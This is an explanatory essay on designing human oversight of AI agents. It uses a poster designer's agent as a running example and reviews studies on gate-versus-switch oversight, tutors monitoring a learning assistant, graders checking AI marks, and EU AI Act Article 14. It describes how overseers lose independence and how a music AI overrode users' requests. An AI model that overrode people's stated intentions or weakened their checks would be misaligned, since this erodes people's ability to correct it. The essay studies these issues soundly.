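Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, treat oversight as watching over a running system rather than being one step in its process. They take this distinction from *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, in which Baum and Laux (2026) compare the two positions to a gate and a switch. If a person is a gate, the process can't produce a result without her. If she is a switch, the process runs by itself, but she can stop it or change the result. Baum and Laux count only the switch as oversight.

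On the poster job, the agent can't email the client until the designer clicks "send", so she is a gate. If the email program instead sent each message after ten minutes unless she cancelled it, she would be a switch. By this definition, a pause point that requires her approval makes her part of the process, and clicking "send" every time doesn't make her an overseer.

This part of the objection is mostly about definitions, and it doesn't show that switches catch more errors than gates. If the designer is at lunch, the gate holds the email and the switch lets it go out, so a gate is safer before a step she can't undo. More practically, Baum and Laux argue that a gate isn't enough, because an overseer also has to be prepared for the role and able to monitor and intervene.

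The stronger part of the objection is about judgment. Baum and Laux ask whether a person could have reached the same judgment without the system. A radiologist who examines the scan herself as well as the AI's warnings could have, but a surgeon who sees the edges of a tumour only through an AI-generated overlay could not. They also describe a clinician who supervises an AI warning system in intensive care and has gradually learned to see risk the way the system does. She can still overrule it, but her judgment is no longer fully independent, and Baum and Laux argue that effective oversight needs some independence.

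Someone who shares creative work with an AI may be in the clinician's position. Suppose the agent's first draft put the concert on 16 May. After three rounds of layout, the designer has seen that date a dozen times and it has started to look right. A colleague seeing the poster for the first time, with the client's brief in hand, isn't used to the date. However, Baum and Laux's argument is conceptual, and they didn't test how often this happens.

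### The case for the person doing the work

The fresh colleague can check the date against the brief, but he doesn't know that the client phoned yesterday and asked for something more sober. The designer knows this, and she can see the agent going wrong while there is still time to redirect it. In Son and colleagues' first Figma study, half the designers noticed while the agent was working that it had misread the task.

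Baum and Laux accept that taking part brings engagement and familiarity. They also cite Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" that automation often makes the remaining human job harder while giving people less practice at it. An overseer who takes no part in the work has to stay alert without the involvement that would help her do so.

The two sides make different predictions:

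| Situation | If sharing the work weakens judgment | If sharing the work improves judgment |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misunderstands what the client wants | The designer gradually accepts its interpretation | The designer notices before an outside reviewer would |
| A wrong date appears in every draft | A fresh reviewer is more likely to catch it | The designer does at least as well, because she knows the job |
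| The designer uses the same agent for months | She misses more of its typical mistakes | She learns where it goes wrong and catches more |

Each side could be right about a different kind of mistake. Researchers could test this by planting wrong facts and misread instructions in a set of posters. The designers who made the posters with an agent and reviewers who didn't work on them would then get the same amount of time to check them.

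Sometimes the person doing the work is the only realistic overseer. Baum and Laux suggest two remedies. The organisation can have someone else review the system's overall behaviour, or the interface can show where the person's judgment differs from an independent benchmark. On the poster job, the software could compare the date with the client's original brief and display any mismatch. It shouldn't rely on the agent's summary of the brief, which could repeat the mistake. Baum and Laux acknowledge that neither remedy removes the tension between the two roles.

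### Three months of overseeing a learning assistant

Faas and colleagues studied people who oversaw an AI without sharing its work. Their eight participants were tutors for a German university statistics course in which 159 students discussed exercises with an AI learning assistant. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and give written feedback on how the assistant should have behaved.

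The researchers attended the tutors' weekly meetings for three months, ran two workshops and collected four questionnaires. In the first workshop, tutors said that the oversight work was repetitive and that they couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. One said it "didn't feel like it was the job of a tutor". In week 9, the researchers made six changes to address these complaints.

| Change | What it did | How tutors responded |
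|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose conversations, for example by length | They valued the control and found the work more varied |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors show one another a conversation and comment on it | They valued the sense of community |
| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own feedback | One found it useful but wanted it more often and in real time |
| Save for later | Let tutors set a conversation aside | They discussed it little, though one used it to raise cases with others |
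| Student messaging | Let tutors write to the student concerned | It made some interventions more direct, but students couldn't reply |
| AI behaviour change | Used the tutors' feedback to revise the assistant's instructions once | It made the purpose clearer, but they wanted continuous changes |

On the questionnaires, seven of the eight tutors reported a greater sense of mastery, and the other reported no change. But all except one rated the work as equally or less sociable than before, even though they liked sharing conversations. Faas and colleagues suggest that the feature may have made tutors more aware of the contact they were missing. Tutors also remained unsure whether their feedback mattered.

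That uncertainty arose because the team used the feedback to change the assistant only once. The lecturer wanted to establish the quality of the feedback before letting it affect students. A better screen can't give tutors influence that the organisation has withheld. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the tutors had little causal power.

Tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do. One tutor realised they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and seen it the opposite way in another. Faas and colleagues point out that an interface can reveal such disagreements, but somebody has to choose the standard. On the poster job, the client's brief determines the correct date, but the designer or the client has to decide whether the headline is lively enough.

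The tutors in the study reviewed someone else's conversations after the fact. This gave them distance from the work, but they found the reviewing dull and couldn't see its effects. The distance also didn't guarantee independence. Several tutors liked learning from the assistant's answers, which Faas and colleagues warn could make their judgment depend on the system they were supposed to assess. Making oversight more instructive could therefore make it more pleasant but less independent.

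The researchers didn't measure whether this happened, or how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught. They also had no comparison group, and tutors used the new features for only about three weeks, near the end of a busy term. The study is good evidence of how the work felt to these eight people, but it can't show whether the changes made them better overseers.

### Overseers who go back to doing the job

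The new features drew on earlier workshops, reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. Twelve people with grading experience, in four groups of three, oversaw an AI that had marked student tests in programming or psychology. Each test had two exercises with 41 answers apiece, and participants had 20 minutes to check the marks, which is less than 15 seconds per answer.

Most participants started by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They soon found that they didn't have enough time for this and that it saved no work. Some then looked for the AI's weak points, and others checked students who had narrowly failed. One psychologist said the layout of the answers had sent them back to "old habits of grading exams".

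When the groups discussed what they needed from an interface, the researchers identified four themes:

- *Understanding one's role.* Participants wanted to know what they were responsible for and whether they should be grading or overseeing.
- *Understanding the AI.* They wanted to see its strengths and weaknesses, how confident it was and how it reached a mark.
- *Meaningful work.* They wanted their checking to matter, for instance by preventing an AI error from failing a student.
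- *Contact with others.* They wanted to discuss odd cases with colleagues, and some wanted to discuss marks with the AI as if it were a colleague.

The groups then built paper models of better interfaces. Two groups left out the "accept" and "reject" buttons for individual tests because deciding on every test drew people back into grading. One group also separated finding errors from fixing them.

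Designers who share a canvas with an agent could make a similar mistake. The poster's designer might spend her checking time improving the headline, which she enjoys, and never check the date. A separate view with only the facts to check could help keep checking apart from designing. But removing the approval button for client emails would be a mistake, because the designer can't recall an email, whereas people in the workshops could correct a mark later.

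The researchers learned from the workshops what people wanted after one short exercise. They didn't test the paper interfaces, so it's unclear whether graders would catch more errors with them. Some of the ideas could make oversight worse. One group made the AI look like a penguin that danced when a student's answer was good, and the researchers warn that human-like or friendly designs can encourage bias and over-reliance.

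### One person in two layers

Gaube and colleagues separate doing the work from overseeing it, without always needing two people. In their framework, the *task layer* contains the job, the AI, anyone who works with it and the organisation's rules for the work. The *oversight layer* contains the job of reducing risks, the people who do it, their tools and the rules they follow. Monitoring and intervention connect the two layers.

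A radiologist who uses an AI to help diagnose a patient is working in the task layer. When she overrides a wrong result and reports a pattern of similar errors, she is also working in the oversight layer. The designer makes the same switch when she stops arranging the poster and checks the agent's changes against the brief.

An overseer can't notice or interpret a change without access to the right information. To intervene, she needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action has to be feasible. Turn indicators, contribution labels and pause points support different parts of this process.

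| Pattern | What it supports | On the poster job | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn indicator | Monitoring while the agent works | The cursor shows the agent editing the line with the date | The designer is looking elsewhere |
| Contribution label | Interpreting what the agent changed | A tag reads "changed a fact: date" | The tag is wrong, or the designer shares the agent's misunderstanding |
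| Pause point | Intervening before the result takes effect | The agent holds the email | The designer approves it without checking |

The framework also divides the oversight layer into *real-time oversight*, which deals with single results, *systemic oversight*, which looks for patterns across many jobs, and *compliance oversight*, which enforces laws and contracts. In a design studio, the designer could check each poster, and a colleague could review the agent's change logs once a month to see how often it had altered facts. The colleague would be more independent, but would review the logs too late to catch the first poster with a wrong date.

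Adding overseers can make it unclear who is responsible. The researchers found this risk when they applied their framework to a hiring case with two designated overseers. Similarly, the designer and her colleague could each assume that the other had checked the date. The researchers tried out the framework by using it to describe four kinds of work, including air traffic control and insulin delivery. This shows that it can reveal gaps in a plan, but not that organisations using it prevent more harm.

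### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which could include AI that grades students.

Baum and Laux contrast Article 14 of the EU's AI Act with Article 22 of its data protection law, the GDPR, which concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing". They argue that someone who approves everything without thinking could satisfy the wording of Article 22, because a person was involved. On their reading, Article 14 requires more, because the person must be able to oversee the system effectively. This is two researchers' interpretation, not a court ruling.

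The requirement doesn't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

### Enjoying the work and catching the errors

Research on creative tools rarely measures what oversight requires. *Beyond Productivity* (2025) reviews 173 papers on creativity support tools, 155 of which evaluated people's experience of using a tool to generate ideas. Researchers most often measured general usability, in 101 studies, and 58 studies measured how well a tool supported creativity. To assess partnerships between people and AI, researchers often wrote their own questions, such as whether people felt they were collaborating with the system.

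Singh and colleagues found in their review that co-creative systems with high user control gave people more satisfaction, trust and ownership. The maker of a drawing program would welcome all three, but more trust helps an overseer only if the AI deserves it.

| What oversight requires | How to measure it on the poster job | What creative studies often measure instead |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting errors | Share of the agent's wrong changes the designer finds, and share of its correct changes she rejects by mistake | Whether she feels the poster is hers |
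| Intervening well | Whether she fixes the error without causing another | Whether she was satisfied with the collaboration |
| Recovering | How long it takes to correct every copy, and how much harm occurs first | Which version of the tool she preferred |

Mistaken rejections matter because a designer who rejects everything will catch every error but make the agent useless. Gaube and colleagues' most demanding standard for effective oversight requires the person to correct the AI when it is wrong and rely on it when it is right, so that the two together do better than either alone.

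Ownership might still help oversight indirectly, because a designer who feels that the poster is hers may care more about getting it right. That would support the motivation that Sterz and colleagues require. But she might also become less willing to look for faults in it. The creative studies can't show whether ownership helps or hurts oversight, because they didn't measure ownership and missed errors together. Asking people how well they did wouldn't show this either, since in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' experiment people grew more confident about errors they had missed.

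### Reasoning that people can change

*Who Decides How Knowing Becomes Doing?* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring oversight because it looked at what musicians could do when an AI misread them. The 180 participants ranged from beginners to professionals with decades of experience. Each used three versions of a music generator, all running on GPT-4o, for two weeks at a time and in varying order.

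- The first version returned only the music.
- The second also showed the steps by which the system had interpreted the request, but users couldn't change them.
- The third let users delete or rewrite those steps. It also warned them when the music was drifting towards common defaults and offered alternatives.

One songwriter wanted a rhythm with seven beats to the bar. The first version kept changing it to the usual four. In the second, he could see a planned step to normalise the rhythm, but he couldn't stop it. In the third, he deleted that step and wrote "keep 7/8 pulse", and the next piece kept the seven beats.

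Hu and colleagues conclude that people need access to an AI's reasoning as well as its output, and a way to change that reasoning. The second version let the songwriter diagnose the problem but gave him no way to fix it. On the poster job, the label "changed the date to match the brief" would be more useful if the designer could select the reason and correct it. Otherwise the agent may repeat the change in the next draft.

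Average ratings were highest for the third version and lowest for the first, but the questionnaire almost guaranteed part of this result. One question was whether people could see how the system had interpreted their intentions, which the first version didn't show. The third version also combined editable steps with warnings and alternatives, so the ratings don't show how much each contributed. Editing a step didn't always work either. When a musician deleted an instruction that was spoiling a phrase in the style of Cantonese opera, the next output only partly followed the change. The paper describes this musician inconsistently, as a composition professor in one place and a local musician in another, so the individual accounts call for some caution.

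The interviews also contain an example of the independence problem. A beginner asked for something bright with unusual colours and kept getting piano music in C major. After a few tries, he decided this might be what "bright" meant and stopped asking for other instruments. He said it felt like "the system was teaching me the right answer". The experienced musicians were more likely to notice the AI overwriting their ideas and to object. Expertise may therefore protect people's judgment when they share work with an AI, but six interviewees are too few to establish that.

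### Why a drawing is a weak test of an email

Hu and colleagues write that art has no absolute right or wrong. Their example is Arnold Schoenberg's twelve-tone music, which critics condemned for breaking the rules before it changed modern composition. Without a fixed standard, errors are hard to count. If an AI adds an odd chord and the musician keeps it, she may have missed a mistake or found a good idea.

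Some parts of creative work can be checked, such as whether the AI used the number of beats the songwriter asked for. Researchers could record how often people notice when an AI departs from a request like this. That would test oversight better than asking people whether they enjoyed the session, but it wouldn't show how they behave when they can't undo a mistake.

Someone who can undo anything has little reason to check carefully before accepting a change. If the agent ruins a drawing, she can undo the change and lose only a minute. Being relaxed is sensible there, but we can't infer much from it about what she would do before sending an email. She might slow down because the stakes are higher, or she might click "send" out of habit.

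In their review of AI agents, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) similarly distinguish test environments that researchers can reset from live services, where an agent's actions affect other people. Programming has some of the advantages of both. The work can be important, but version control shows exactly what an agent changed, tests check part of the result, and developers can often reverse a failed change. A shared canvas with a good version history offers some of the same protection until the poster leaves the canvas.

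Zhu and Cai also warn that an approval request can arrive after the important decision. By the time the poster agent requests approval to send the email, the designer may have approved the wrong date in three layouts. She can still stop the email, but to catch the error she would have to question a date she has already accepted several times.

Drawing studies also usually leave out people other than the participant who would have to live with a mistake. Zhu and Cai distinguish the person who gives an agent a job from those its actions affect, who may need their own way to complain or get a remedy. Concertgoers who turn up on the wrong day because of the poster had no part in making it and no chance to correct it. It would be worth asking a colleague who hasn't worked on the poster to check the date against the client's brief before the email goes out.
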